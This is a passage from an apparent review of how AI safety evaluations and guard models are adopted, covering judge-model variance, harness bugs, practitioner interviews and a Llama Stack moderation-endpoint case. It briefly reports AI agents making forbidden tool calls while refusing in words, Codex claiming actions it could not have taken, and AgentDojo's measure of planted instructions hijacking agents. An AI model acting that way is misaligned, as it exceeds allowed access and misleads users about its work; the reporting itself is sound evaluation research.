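Zhang also tried other judge models. GLM-5 gave an average harmful rate of 14.2 percent, much higher than Sonnet's 7.9, but the two judges had different instructions. Zhang's published rates for Sonnet average 17.0 percent under the instructions that GLM-5 used. GLM-5 therefore gave a lower rate than Sonnet under the same instructions, and the wording explains its higher average. A third judge, MiniMax M2, averaged 8.6 percent, compared with 11.6 for Sonnet under matching instructions. In this experiment, changing the judge model moved the average by about 3 points, less than rewording the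 instructions could.

Without human labels, Zhang can't determine which wording is most accurate. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges against reference labels for Chinese replies. Several models had produced the labels, and experts had partly checked them. On deliberately disguised requests, no judge had both the highest recall and the lowest false-positive rate.

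### Changing the answer format or the part of the record

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* compares five models' answers to the same safety questions in multiple-choice and free-text formats. On BBQ, a test of social bias, 83.0 percent of answers were safe with multiple choice and 99.2 percent with free text. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 8.4 points to less than 2.5. Free text raised the share of safe answers on TruthfulQA by 5.7 points but lowered accuracy on MMLU by 9.2 points, so more lenient scoring of free text is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

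A host system can accidentally change a test's format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that TruthfulQA scores fell by 1 to 38 points, depending on the model, when software split each task among several model calls and almost none of those calls received the answer options. Restoring the options recovered 40 to 89 percent of the overall loss. An adopter who saw only the lower score might have blamed the agent design for making the model less safe.

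A bug in answer extraction also produced a 48-point difference that the study nearly reported. The faulty scores looked plausible, and only a manual check of replies against scores revealed the error.

Harnesses that test agents can also give different results because they score different parts of the record. Masters and colleagues reanalysed 4,855 runs that the GAP benchmark had labelled safe based on the agent's written reply. In 1,002 of them (20.6 percent), the agent had made a forbidden tool call, usually while refusing in words. A harness that scores only the reply would pass all 1,002 runs.

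### Moving a safety test into Inspect

A port is a new implementation of an existing test inside another harness. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, who maintain Inspect Evals, check that a port's results fall within 5 percent of the original's. Their paper, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), describes larger deviations as fairly common, because papers often omit details such as the sampling temperature. To save money, contributors often test ports on only 10 to 20 percent of the data.

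That is a weak check for a small safety test. Suppose the test has 400 prompts, the true harmful rate is 20 percent, and a contributor runs 80 of the prompts. The standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 80) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 points. If the limit means 5 percentage points, a perfect port would fail about one time in four by chance, and a port that was really 5 points off would pass about half the time.

Some differences are found only when someone rewrites the code. MACHIAVELLI measures how often a model acts unethically in text adventure games. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* reports that the original code picks a random action whenever the model fails to return a valid choice, a rule the porter could not find in the benchmark's paper. Claude Haiku's replies nearly always began with a statement that it needed to think, despite instructions to give only a number. Under the original rule, a model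 like this could play much of the game at random. Its score would then approach 100, the value for a random player, and would be a poor measure of its ethics.

The original code also treated missing scores as zero. Inspect could not process missing scores, and this incompatibility exposed the hidden assumption by forcing the porter to deal with the missing values.

A port can change the judge and the scale as well. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT* uses GPT-4o as the judge by default and scores compliance with forbidden requests from 0 to 5, while Khan and Hadfield-Menell used GPT-4o-mini and a scale from 0 to 1. The port also skips judge replies it can't parse. If the judge refuses to grade the most harmful answers, skipping them makes the tested model look safer.

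An adopter can check a port more precisely by measuring how often the old and new scoring code disagree on the same saved replies. Even 80 replies can be informative if both use the same judge with random sampling turned off. The adopter can then check the other half of the port by comparing the exact prompts that each harness sends.

Recomputing published results requires saved records, which are often missing. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, tried to recompute results for 124 units in Inspect Evals and found enough evidence for only 14. One case they could examine was AgentDojo, which measures how often planted instructions take over an AI agent. Under the published calculation, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in 20.8 percent of cases and against GPT-4o-mini in 27.2 percent. An alternative calculation, which Qin and Tong regard as disputed, accounts for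 whether the agent completed its ordinary task. It gave 32.0 and 19.7 percent, reversing their order. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under all five calculations they tried, so the choice of calculation would matter only to an adopter deciding between Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini.

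## What adopters report in issue trackers and surveys

Researchers found most of the disagreements between harnesses by looking for them, but adopters run into problems while doing other work. Some adopters describe these problems in GitHub issue trackers, which are public lists where a project's users report faults, request features and ask questions. Surveys and interviews also reach people who never post in an issue tracker, including some who considered a safety component and rejected it.

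### Sorting the issues of 57 harnesses

Zhao and colleagues began their study of evaluation harnesses with 45 projects from a community list of machine-learning tools. They then searched GitHub for phrases found in those projects' descriptions, such as "evaluation library", and ended up with 57. They required each project to have at least 500 stars (users' public bookmarks) and some activity in the past year. The 57 include lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, but also tools for speech recognition, computer vision and robotics, so many of the problems are unrelated to safety tests.

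Two of the researchers read the documentation of every harness, ran parts of some, and divided the work into five stages:

- Provisioning: installing the software and setting up access keys.
- Specification: connecting the model, the test data, the reference answers and any judge model.
- Execution: running the model on the test inputs.
- Assessment: scoring each answer and combining the scores.
- Reporting: presenting the results in charts, tables or alerts.

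The researchers then collected all 19,638 issues that users had opened by 6 January 2026. That was too many to read, so they used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify them. It labeled 16,560 as being about running an evaluation, and assigned one stage and one root cause to nearly every one of those.

To check the classifier, two researchers labelled a random sample of 377 issues by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

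κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two labellers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck. The researchers agreed on the root cause of 78 percent of the relevant issues, a kappa of 0.758. They then settled their differences and revised the classifier's instructions until its labels matched theirs. It reached 89.3 percent agreement on root causes, a kappa of 0.873.

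That figure may be too high, because the researchers tuned the instructions on this sample and don't describe a final check on a new one. Even at 89.3 percent, the classifier would get about 1,770 of the 16,560 root causes wrong. That many errors would hardly affect the largest classes, which hold thousands of issues, but could distort the counts for the two smallest, which hold fewer than 500 each.

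### What goes wrong in a harness

The specification stage accounts for 41.4 percent of the issues, more than any other stage. Nearly half of the problems with connecting a model involve remote services, for example failed logins, changed addresses or request limits. Of the problems with test inputs, 76.4 percent involve stored datasets, for example ones that have disappeared or changed format.

| Root cause | Share of issues | What it looks like |
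|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 24.3% | A harness has no code for splitting a model across several GPUs |
| Documentation gap | 20.3% | A feature exists, but its instructions are missing or out of date |
| Missing validation | 17.2% | The harness accepts an invalid input and carries on |
| Algorithmic error | 8.3% | A scoring function uses the wrong formula |
| Broken outside dependency | 7.6% | A dataset becomes unavailable after a change at its host |
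| Configuration error | 7.0% | A setting never reaches the code that needs it |
| Incompatible environment | 5.2% | The software runs only with certain hardware or Python versions |
| Architectural constraint | 3.3% | A fix would require redesigning part of the harness |
| Interface mismatch | 3.0% | Two connected parts expect different data formats |
| Resource mishandling | 2.9% | The harness fails to release GPU memory |

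The three largest classes make up 61.7 percent of the issues. Users usually notice a missing feature, as one did when a run across several GPUs ended in an assertion error, but missing validation can be much harder to notice. COMET, a tool that scores translations, has a setting that selects the mathematical function sparsemax. Two of its model types accept the setting but don't pass it on, so they use a different function without any warning. Zhao and colleagues use this case to argue for stricter validation, but it also fits their definition of a configuration error, so the boundaries between classes are blurry.

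Algorithmic errors, most of which concern scoring, are fewer but can produce convincing wrong results. Intersection over union is a standard measure of how well a model has outlined an object in an image. With TP for correctly marked pixels, FP for wrongly marked ones and FN for missed ones, it is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

The intersection over union (IoU) metric in Hugging Face's Evaluate library left out false positives, which turned it into recall. If a model marks 80 of an object's 100 pixels along with 60 pixels of background, its IoU is 80/160, or 0.5, but the faulty code would return 0.8. A test harness with the same fault would ignore false alarms from guard models and give a perfect score to one that flagged every message.

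One user found an error in a library by checking it against another implementation. A user of lm-evaluation-harness noticed a fault in a summarisation metric because nearly every score was close to 1.0, far from the published results. Such errors can last a long time if nobody has a second result to compare against.

A scoring rule that works for one dataset can also fail on another. In the social bias test BBQ, some correct answers are "unknown", and lm-evaluation-harness looked for those answers at fixed positions in a list. When a user ran the test on a dataset with a different layout, the harness misclassified more than 8,000 answers without raising an error.

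The clearest interface mismatch in the study is between two programs that lm-evaluation-harness can use to run a model. Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, with one program and 0.070 with the other, because the programs split text into tokens and controlled generation differently. An adopter who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model knew almost nothing.

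### How much of this is an interface problem

Interface mismatches account for just 3.0 percent of the issues, but this class includes only cases in which connected parts disagree about data types, formats or function calls. Broken dependencies, lost settings and incompatible environments also involve assumptions about the component's surroundings. Together with interface mismatches, they account for 22.7 percent of the issues. Adding missing validation brings the total to about 40 percent, and adding documentation gaps brings it to about 60 percent, though many of those issues probably have little to do with the host system.

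The study therefore can't show how often interface assumptions cause failure, because the answer depends on what counts as an interface assumption. The 41.4 percent figure also depends partly on the counting rules. When a problem affected several stages, the researchers assigned it to the earliest stage that blocked the user, which moves some issues from scoring to specification. Users who can't connect their model also never get far enough to report a scoring error.

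Feature requests also make up much of the count. Excluding them and the documentation gaps would raise the share of algorithmic errors from 8.3 to about 15 percent. Zhao and colleagues did not weight issues by severity, so a confusing installation guide counts as much as the fault that misclassified 8,000 answers.

The 500-star requirement leaves out small projects and the private harnesses that companies build. Popular projects also attract more reports, so a few busy trackers can dominate the totals. And because the study combines issues from each project's whole history, some of the faults may no longer exist.

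The most serious limitation of these reports is that people can report only what they notice. Only 22.8 percent of the 57 harnesses can estimate the uncertainty of a score, so many users have no easy way to tell a fault from ordinary variation. Only four can take test inputs from live traffic, which would show adopters how a component performs on their own users' messages. A low share of reported scoring errors may therefore mean that scoring usually works, or that users rarely notice when it fails.

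### The missing study of guardrails

No comparable study of guardrail libraries or guard models seems to exist, even though many of them, including NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, have public issue trackers. The nearest studies cover general software for language models. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) examines 313 bug fixes in two widely used libraries and concludes that most of the bugs got past the developers' tests because the tests were inadequate.

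*When Agents Fail* (2026) draws on 1,891 GitHub repositories that use popular agent libraries such as LangChain. It excludes the library developers' own repositories, so the bugs it studies come from adopters' systems. A study of guardrails could use the same design. A guardrail developer's issue tracker would miss many such problems, because adopters have no reason to report faults in their own integration code there.

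*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the problem of parsing a guard model's verdict. The harness is the code that surrounds an AI agent, reads the model's output and carries out its requests. The researchers looked for bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles that response badly. They started with 32,373 issues from four projects, filtered out irrelevant and little-discussed ones, read the remaining 3,037, and found 255 such bugs.

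In 108 of the 255 bugs, the agent appeared to work normally but the result was wrong. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex told a user that it had opened a browser's developer tools and checked the network traffic, though the user had never given it access to those tools. Another 71 were crashes.

The mix of bugs varied greatly between projects. Silent errors made up 56 of 82 bugs in Codex but only 5 of 47 in LangChain, where 37 were crashes. In the most discussed LangChain issue, the program stopped because it couldn't parse a model's greeting. The issue drew 81 comments, probably because the failure was obvious. Code that accepts any output avoids such crashes but may hide the failure, as with the guard-model wrapper that treats garbled text as valid.

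The sample probably favours obvious failures. Chen and colleagues kept only issues with a linked code change, comments from several other people, or both, depending on the project. These criteria would usually exclude a silent error that one person noticed and nobody else discussed.

Users and developers also disagreed about who should fix these bugs. Users often asked for more checks in the surrounding code, while developers sometimes blamed the model or were slow to respond. Adopters of guard models could face the same disagreement, since fixing a wrong verdict might fall to the model's developer, the maintainers of a guardrail library, or whoever wrote the serving software.

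### What a survey and a convening add

The AI Alliance, a group of more than 140 companies, universities and other organisations, surveyed its members on open-source AI safety in 2024. Spisak, Greco and colleagues report 110 responses. The top request was for better safety evaluations, because respondents didn't trust the current benchmarks. Automated red-teaming and better guardrails came next. The ranking doesn't show whether respondents wanted guardrails that are more accurate or easier to connect.

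Respondents rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10 and gave legal reasons as their main motive, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction. Their organisations had joined the Alliance, which has a programme on AI safety, so they may care more about safety than most adopters do. About half came from enterprises, which make up only 19 percent of the Alliance's members, and the largest group of respondents was in the United States. Meta, which develops Llama Guard, and IBM, which develops Granite Guardian, lead the Alliance's work on safety.

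According to the report by François and colleagues from the 2024 Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, duplicated tools and poor interoperability make safety measures slower and more expensive to deploy. This mostly affects people who build on open models, because closed models often come with filters. Adopters also struggle to find a classifier that meets their needs for speed, accuracy and behaviour. About two-thirds of the filters in the convening's comparison support only English.

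Because taxonomies differ, a developer combining several datasets to fine-tune a model may also have to relabel them first. François and colleagues do not estimate how long this takes, but at one minute per sample, the 12,327 GuardZoo samples that needed a human decision would take about 205 hours. Adopters who use a finished guard model avoid this work unless they want to retrain the model or test it on several datasets.

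Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, a summary of the same meeting, also mentions high deployment costs and a lack of expertise. Developers have to run time-consuming tests themselves because there is no standard way to compare classifiers across languages and types of content.

The convening does not independently confirm the Alliance's findings. François and colleagues credit the Alliance with identifying some of the difficulties, including poor interoperability. Joseph Spisak of Meta, the first contributor named on the Alliance's survey, also took part in the convening and co-authored its report.

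The participants were mostly researchers, policy specialists and people who develop AI tools. They came from Meta, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Mistral and Ai2, among others, all of which release guard models or moderation tools. The published list includes nobody from a bank, a hospital or a retailer. They were mostly describing such adopters' problems from the supplier's side, though they may well understand them.

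### What interviewees say about using released tools

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who test language-model systems for stereotypes and other demeaning treatment of social groups. Six worked at big technology companies, three at AI start-ups, two at large companies in other industries, and one at a non-profit. The interviewees knew of many public tools and datasets, including Llama Guard, but no more than two of them used any given one.

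All 12 participants had rejected tools that were not specific enough to their systems. One said that tests based on ordinary conversations did not suit a workplace assistant, so the team wrote its own. Five said they couldn't use any public tool because none met their needs. Half were uncomfortable using public benchmarks because a model might have seen the answers in training.

Several interviewees also had trouble understanding the results. One described getting a number and having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Adopters face the same question when they set a threshold on a guard model's score. Two interviewees had decided against tools for checking live systems because of runtime problems, either slowness or limits on input length.

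None of the 12 interviewees reported giving up a tool because its results were unreliable, although researchers have documented many such problems. Harvey and colleagues suggest that people reject tools for other reasons before they check reliability. Another possibility is that the interviewees had unreliable results but didn't notice them, and so couldn't report them, because such results are hard to spot without repeated tests.

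Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that their 12 interviewees are not a representative sample. They sent cold emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements. Those who had struggled with public tools may have been more willing to talk, so agreement among all 12 doesn't show that nearly every adopter has the same experience.

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 AI audit practitioners in 27 sessions and catalogued 390 tools. Despite this large supply, they found that auditors also often adapted a tool heavily or built their own. One government auditor described having to combine open-source tools without a guide, and said "you need to have expertise to know what to look for". Another estimated that 90 percent of the work was figuring out what a dataset's tables and columns meant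 and whether they could be joined.

That last complaint is about an undocumented schema (the names and meanings of the fields that programs exchange). Other complaints are legal rather than technical. External auditors feared that a company might sue them for collecting data from its website, and a journalist described needing a lot of legal advice before releasing one tool. Auditors who examine someone else's system face different obstacles from adopters who control their own.

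Ojewale and colleagues recruited mainly through their professional networks and interviewed only people in North America or Europe. They cite an earlier survey of 152 auditors, in which 62 percent used existing tools but only 7 percent followed a standard framework for the whole audit. People can therefore adopt many released tools and still connect them in their own way each time.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied the use of software that checks whether a model treats groups of people fairly. They held think-aloud interviews, in which people describe their thoughts as they work, and then ran an anonymous survey. They concluded that toolkits should do more to help practitioners apply them in context and discuss the results with colleagues. Think-aloud sessions could be especially useful for guard models,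 because an observer can see when a participant unknowingly chooses the wrong template.

### Where complaints and stated needs agree

| Problem | In harness issue trackers | In surveys and interviews |
|---|---|---|
| The tool doesn't do what the adopter needs | Missing features cause 24.3% of issues | All 12 people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had rejected tools as too general |
| The tool is hard to understand | Documentation gaps cause 20.3% | Interviewees couldn't interpret a score by itself |
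| The tool is hard to connect | 41.4% arise where outside parts connect | Convening participants reported poor interoperability |
| The results may be wrong | Algorithmic errors cause 8.3% | Alliance members most wanted better safety evaluations |
| Nobody has time to use it | Not a category | Interviewees built their own tools instead of searching |

The clearest finding common to issue trackers and interviews is that released tools often lack something the adopter needs. A missing feature is a different problem from a test that is too general, because a maintainer can add support for several GPUs once and help everyone, but a test for one company's workplace assistant may be useless to anyone else.

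The Alliance survey and the harness issues differ most on whether results can be trusted. Distrust of benchmarks ranked first in the survey, but scoring errors are a small share of the issues. Part of the reason is that a benchmark can be a poor test because of mislabelled questions or leaked answers, even when the harness scores it perfectly. Someone who distrusts a benchmark for those reasons may stop using it without opening an issue.

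Issspelling reports and interviews also cover different stages of adoption. People usually open an issue after they have tried to install or run a tool, whereas many of the interviewees explained why they had chosen not to use one. Neither group is a good source on components that an adopter installed and believes to be working but has never checked.

### Time, incentives and expertise

Some teams don't adopt tools because they lack time or interest, which good documentation and a standard interface would not change. One interviewee told Harvey and colleagues that it was hard to get time even to look for tools that "probably exist", so the team usually made its own. Others said that their employers gave them little incentive to measure stereotypes compared with more ordinary product faults. One of them tended to put off measuring a harm if there was no clear plan for reducing it.

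Company rules are another obstacle. One interviewee's employer had promised customers not to send their data outside the company, which ruled out some public tools. A guard model that runs on the company's own machines would solve that problem, but a better adapter for a hosted model wouldn't. Another interviewee's team had to recreate a dataset because its licence didn't allow the company to use it.

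The high rating for safety in the Alliance survey is consistent with these accounts. Saying that safety matters is easy, and even a company that cares about it may give its engineers no time to test a guardrail. Mozilla notes that start-ups and large corporations differ in resources and exposure to risk, so the same tool may be practical for only one of them.

How much a difficult interface hinders adoption also depends on the team's time and expertise. If connecting a guard model takes two weeks, a team with two days will give up or skip the testing. Reducing the work to one day would help that team, but not one whose manager has allowed no time. An engineer who knows how chat templates work may need only minutes to fix a fault that another engineer would never notice.

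Lack of time is a good explanation when an adopter never installs a component or installs it without testing. It can't explain why the same model scores 0.615 in one serving program and 0.070 in another. More time might help someone discover that difference, but the fault would still be in how the parts connect.

Researchers could measure the effects of the interface and of limited time by asking engineers to add a guard model to a small test application. All of them would get the developer's usual documentation, and half would also get a working adapter. Within each group, some would have two hours and others two days. If the adapter helped even those with two days, the interface would be an obstacle. If extra time removed most of the errors without the adapter, employers could help more by giving engineers time to test.

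## Case reports of integrations that went wrong

Issue counts show where faults cluster, but not how a single fault arises or whom it could affect. Open-source projects publish every change to their code, so readers can trace one fault line by line. Llama Stack provides an especially clear record. It is a server that began as an attempt to give applications built on Meta's Llama models a standard interface.

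In August 2025, Llama Stack put Llama Guard behind a copy of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the web address where programs send text to be checked for safety. Adopters whose code already worked with OpenAI's service could switch to Llama Guard with few changes. But that code may rely on the meaning of OpenAI's results as well as their format. OpenAI's classifier returns a calibrated score for each of 13 harm categories, according to Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation*.

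### Fourteen categories translated into thirteen

The patch that added the endpoint, Llama Stack's *feat* (2025), includes a translation table. For each OpenAI category, it lists the Llama Guard categories that count towards it. When Llama Guard returns a code, the software switches on every OpenAI category whose list includes that code, with these results:

| Llama Guard's verdict | OpenAI categories switched on |
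|---|---|
| S1, violent crimes | violence, violence/graphic, harassment/threatening, hate/threatening, illicit/violent |
| S2, non-violent crimes | illicit |
| S3, sex crimes | sexual |
| S4, child exploitation | harassment, harassment/threatening, sexual/minors |
| S6, specialised advice | self-harm/instructions |
| S9, indiscriminate weapons | illicit/violent |
| S10, hate | hate, hate/threatening |
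| S11, suicide and self-harm | self-harm, self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions |
| S12, sexual content | sexual |
| S5, S7, S8, S13 and S14 | none of the thirteen |

Llama Guard has no category for harassment, so the patch's table maps "harassment" to child exploitation, without explanation. An adopter who sends "harassment" cases to a moderator would therefore send only child exploitation, which needs a very different response from ordinary bullying. An adopter who checked the "sexual/minors" flag first would still handle these cases properly, because that flag would also be on.

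Several other rows make sense in only one direction. A graphic description of violence may well count as a violent crime, but many violent crimes involve no graphic text or hatred. If a user asks how to rob a shop at knifepoint and Llama Guard correctly returns S1, the adopter receives five flags, including one for threatening hate. If Llama Guard labels a tax tip as specialised advice, the adopter receives a flag for self-harm instructions.

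Seven extra categories, with names such as "custom/privacy_violation", cover the harms missing from OpenAI's list. An adopter's existing code wouldn't check for these names, because OpenAI's service never returns them.

Llama Stack raised an error if any of the thirteen names was missing from its response, but it did not check their meanings. The response format also allowed only true or false for each category, so a developer could not mark harassment as "not checked".

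The interface assumption that failed here concerned the taxonomy. Publishing the table in the documentation might have been enough to expose the problem with the harassment row, since anyone who runs a moderation team would probably question it. A test with one message per category, such as an insult that should trigger only "harassment", would also have caught it.

### Harmless messages with the highest possible score

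The same patch assigns 1.0 in every category to content that Llama Guard classifies as safe. For unsafe content, it assigns 1.0 to the flagged categories and 0.0 to the rest. Even if the programmer meant 1.0 as full confidence in the "safe" verdict, that wouldn't explain the zeros for unsafe content.

Some adopters ignore the true-or-false flags and set their own thresholds. TrueFoundry sells a product that lets them choose one for each of OpenAI's categories. Suppose an adopter alerts a crisis team whenever the self-harm score exceeds 0.5. With Llama Stack's scores, the team would receive every harmless message along with the real self-harm cases. A request for help with fraud would score 0.0, making it one of the few messages that didn't trigger an alert.

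The crisis team would notice this within minutes, but an adopter who charted only average scores might miss it. If 5 percent of messages were unsafe for reasons unrelated to violence, the average violence score would be 0.95. If that share doubled, the average would fall to 0.90, and the traffic would appear safer on the chart.

Adopters who used only the overall "flagged" value would have avoided both problems. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* describes two guardrails for OpenAI's own service, a simple one that reads only this value and a detailed one that checks individual categories.

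Even the overall value could be wrong, because one unknown code makes the patch disregard any valid ones. If Llama Guard returned "unsafe" with the valid code S1 and the unknown code S15, the software would log a warning and report the message as safe. Output that is neither a "safe" nor an "unsafe" verdict raises an error instead.

The endpoint also lost information from its input. It accepts plain text with no speaker label, and the software attributes all of it to the user, so Llama Guard would classify a chatbot's reply as if a user had written it. If an adopter sent a list of ten comments, the software returned one result for the whole list. Meta's template instructs the model to classify only the last message, so a harmful third comment could have passed.

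The patch added two tests, one with a safe prompt and one with an unsafe prompt. They evidently didn't require the safe prompt to score lower than the unsafe one, a check that would have exposed the reversed scores.

### How the interface lost its categories and then its place

The translation table lasted about a week at most. A copy of Llama Stack from 6 August doesn't include it, and a patch dated 13 August removed it. In *chore*, the contributor slekkala1 (2025) explained that the change was needed "to be compliant with model policies for LLAMA" and acknowledged that the endpoint would lose its compatibility with OpenAI. slekkala1 mentioned neither the table's harassment row nor a complaint from an adopter, so there is no evidence that the table misled anyone in practice.

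After the change, the endpoint returned Llama Guard's own category names. This was more accurate, but the address and overall layout stayed the same, so code written for the old names could still call the endpoint. A lookup of "harassment" would now either crash or, if the programmer had set missing categories to false, never report any harassment. The endpoint still gave safe content scores of 1.0 and kept its rule for unknown codes. In October, Llama Stack's code still described the endpoint as OpenAI-compatible.

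In March 2026, Sébastien Han of Red Hat proposed deleting the whole safety interface (Han, 2026, *refactor!: remove Safety/Shields API and all connected code*). Han's reasons were that the project had already deprecated its "shields", its name for guardrails, and that the surrounding platform could enforce safety better with tools such as NeMo Guardrails. The proposal removed about 10,600 lines of code, including the connections to Llama Guard and six other safety services.

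In the first version of the proposal, the server would still have accepted a request with the guardrails setting but ignored the setting, so an adopter's program would have kept running without any checks. Later edits also deleted the setting from the interface.

Deleting the moderation endpoint also raised the project's score for conformance with OpenAI's interface from 87.8 to 89.0 percent, apparently because the score covers only endpoints that exist. An adopter who compared the two releases by this score would have seen a small improvement, even though the later release had lost a safety feature.

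The proposal was still a draft on 1 April 2026, and it is unclear whether the project ever merged it in that form. The project, now called OGX, did move in the same direction, and its version 1.0 checks content by calling a moderation service that the adopter provides. Red Hat's *Support removals* lists the safety and shields interfaces as deprecated in version 3.5 of OpenShift AI, the company's platform for running AI models. Red Hat's *Using FMS Guardrails for AI safety* for the same release still includes instructions for running guardrails through OGX with an outside provider.

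### A topic filter that received one character at a time

Changes in Llama Stack affected Red Hat's developer platform, among other products. The platform used a shield from another Red Hat team to check whether users' questions were on topic. Dubrick reported in *Spike*, a task in Red Hat's public issue tracker, that with newer versions of Llama Stack the shield was checking the whole conversation "character by character in a stream" and giving inconsistent results.

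A topic filter needs a complete question. After a few characters of "How do I delete a cluster?", it has almost nothing to classify, and its result may change several times before the question ends. As with guard models that check unfinished replies, the input no longer had the form the filter assumed, but here a software upgrade caused the mismatch.

The shield also depended on one version of Llama Stack, 0.2.22. Red Hat (2025) describes moving it to version 0.3 as a separate task, which was holding up the upgrade of the whole server. The shield's maintainers would probably not get to it that year. This failure was easier to identify than the inconsistent verdicts. Customers probably never encountered those verdicts, because the product's current release still used the older version.

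The task for moving the shield includes a sensible test with one question that the shield should block and one that it should allow. To catch the streaming problem, the team would have had to run the test more than once with streaming turned on, because an inconsistent filter can pass a single trial. The team would have known to do this if a release note had said that shields would now receive partial text.

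Dubrick also questioned whether the filter should exist, because another Red Hat assistant had no strict topic limits, few customers had raised concerns about them, and each customer could perhaps decide what to restrict. Red Hat eventually closed the upgrade task as obsolete. A difficult integration can lead a team to reconsider a safeguard as well as repair it, though this filter concerned relevance more than harm.

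### Two users whose guard model returned "safe"

Individual adopters usually have less information to work with than a product team. The user jamie-de, in *Seems not working correctly?*, found that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 returned "safe" for requests such as how to make bombs. When it did return "unsafe", the category made no sense. The 8-billion-parameter version seemed to work. Meta's staff asked for examples, and jamie-de replied that the template had been applied incorrectly.

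The input was again not in the form the tool expected, and jamie-de noticed only because the right answer was obvious. Meta had already published the template, so more documentation might not have helped. Testing a reference input with a known verdict at installation would have revealed the error.

Some of the errors may have come from the small model itself rather than the template. The small model did much worse than the larger one in Mo and colleagues' tests, and jamie-de didn't post any verdicts from after the correction.

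In the second case, *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, the user celmore25 changed the prompt to replace the standard categories with two new ones, politics and competitors of the bank JP Morgan. In the test conversation, a customer asks about savings rates and then about doing the same with Goldman Sachs. Llama Guard 2 kept returning "safe" despite the new prompt.

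Meta's staff replied that the model could still struggle with categories unlike those in ordinary content moderation. They tried two changes to the prompt and reported the score for "unsafe" each time:

| Prompt | Score for "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| celmore25's original wording | 0.020 |
| Fuller rule that names Goldman Sachs and two other banks | 0.148 |
| Added note saying that the conversation breaks the rule | 0.202 |

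The last score is still far below 0.5, even though the note practically gives the model the answer. A threshold of 0.1 would catch this message with the fuller rule, but Meta's staff gave no scores for harmless banking questions, so celmore25 couldn't tell how many of those it would also block. Meta's staff also suggested fine-tuning the model on the new categories.

celmore25 assumed the model could enforce their policy, an easy mistake to make because the prompt has space for custom categories. Meta's staff had mentioned a similar complaint about the first Llama Guard, so they knew of the limit. A sentence in the documentation about which kinds of category the model can't enforce would have saved celmore25 the experiment. *DynaGuard* later found the same weakness in Llama Guard 3 across hundreds of examples, so it's unlikely that celmore25 had just picked an unrepresentative conversation.

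Without that kind of follow-up, a case shows that a fault can happen but not how often. Suppose 10,000 adopters install a guard model and ten post a report like jamie-de's. If half of the adopters with the fault notice it, and half of those post, 40 adopters have the fault, or 0.4 percent. If one in ten notices it, and one in ten of those posts, 1,000 have it, or 10 percent. Nobody has measured what share of adopters notice faults in guard models, or what share of those post about them.

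### Small settings that stop or weaken a check

Some adopters document the problems they solved so that others can avoid them. fips-agents' *Configure Safety Shields* is a guide to running Llama Guard 4 in versions of OGX that still had shields. It describes several faults unrelated to how well the model recognises harm.

Most of these failures stop the program. OGX's default limit on a verdict was 4,096 tokens, which was also the limit for input and output combined in the guide's set-up. This left no room for the message, so the model server rejected the request. A verdict needs at most about 20 tokens, so the guide sets the limit to 128. A 24-gigabyte GPU ran out of memory even though the model took up only 16.5 gigabytes. The model server that Red Hat shipped at the time was also too old to read the compressed model's settings.

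Two other faults are harder to notice. If the adopter puts the guard model's name in the "model" field, OGX ignores it without reporting an error, because it reads the name from a different field. If the adopter supplies a configuration file containing only a few additions, that file replaces the original, which removes the safety components that came with OGX.

The guide's set-up ends with two test messages, a question about healthy breakfasts and a request for instructions to make methamphetamine. This test would catch a missing shield or a badly wrong template, but a guard model that catches only half of unsafe messages would still pass it about half the time.

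The people who connect these components sometimes test even less. In April 2025, a contributor corrected the format of the messages that Llama Stack sent to NVIDIA's safety service, then sent the service the message "You are stupid." and confirmed that the request succeeded. This showed that the two programs could exchange messages, but not that the service's verdict was right.

Errors in documentation can also break an integration. When OpenAI added moderation results to its ordinary chat responses, a developer reported in *New feature*, on the company's forum, that programs calling the service directly received the results in a different part of the response than the documentation said. Code that looked in the documented place and treated a missing result as "not flagged" would let every message through.

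## How safety components change or disappear after adoption

An adopter can connect a guard model correctly, test it, and still get different verdicts a year later without changing any code. This version drift happens in four ways:

- The developer updates the component but keeps its name.
- A new release uses a different list of harm categories.
- Something the component depends on changes, as when newer versions of Llama Stack fed Red Hat's topic filter one character at a time.
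- The developer withdraws the component.

### One toxicity scorer for a whole field

The Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that has scored text for toxicity since 2017. A program sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

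They found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 18 are general critiques, 83 evaluate it as a classifier, and 140 rely on its scores as measurements: 61 to grade language models' outputs, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data.

Google's Perspective API was fast, covered 18 languages and had the company's reputation behind it. It supplied the toxicity scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences for testing whether language models produce toxic text, and for HELM, Stanford's public comparison of language models. Researchers then had a further reason to use it, because their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

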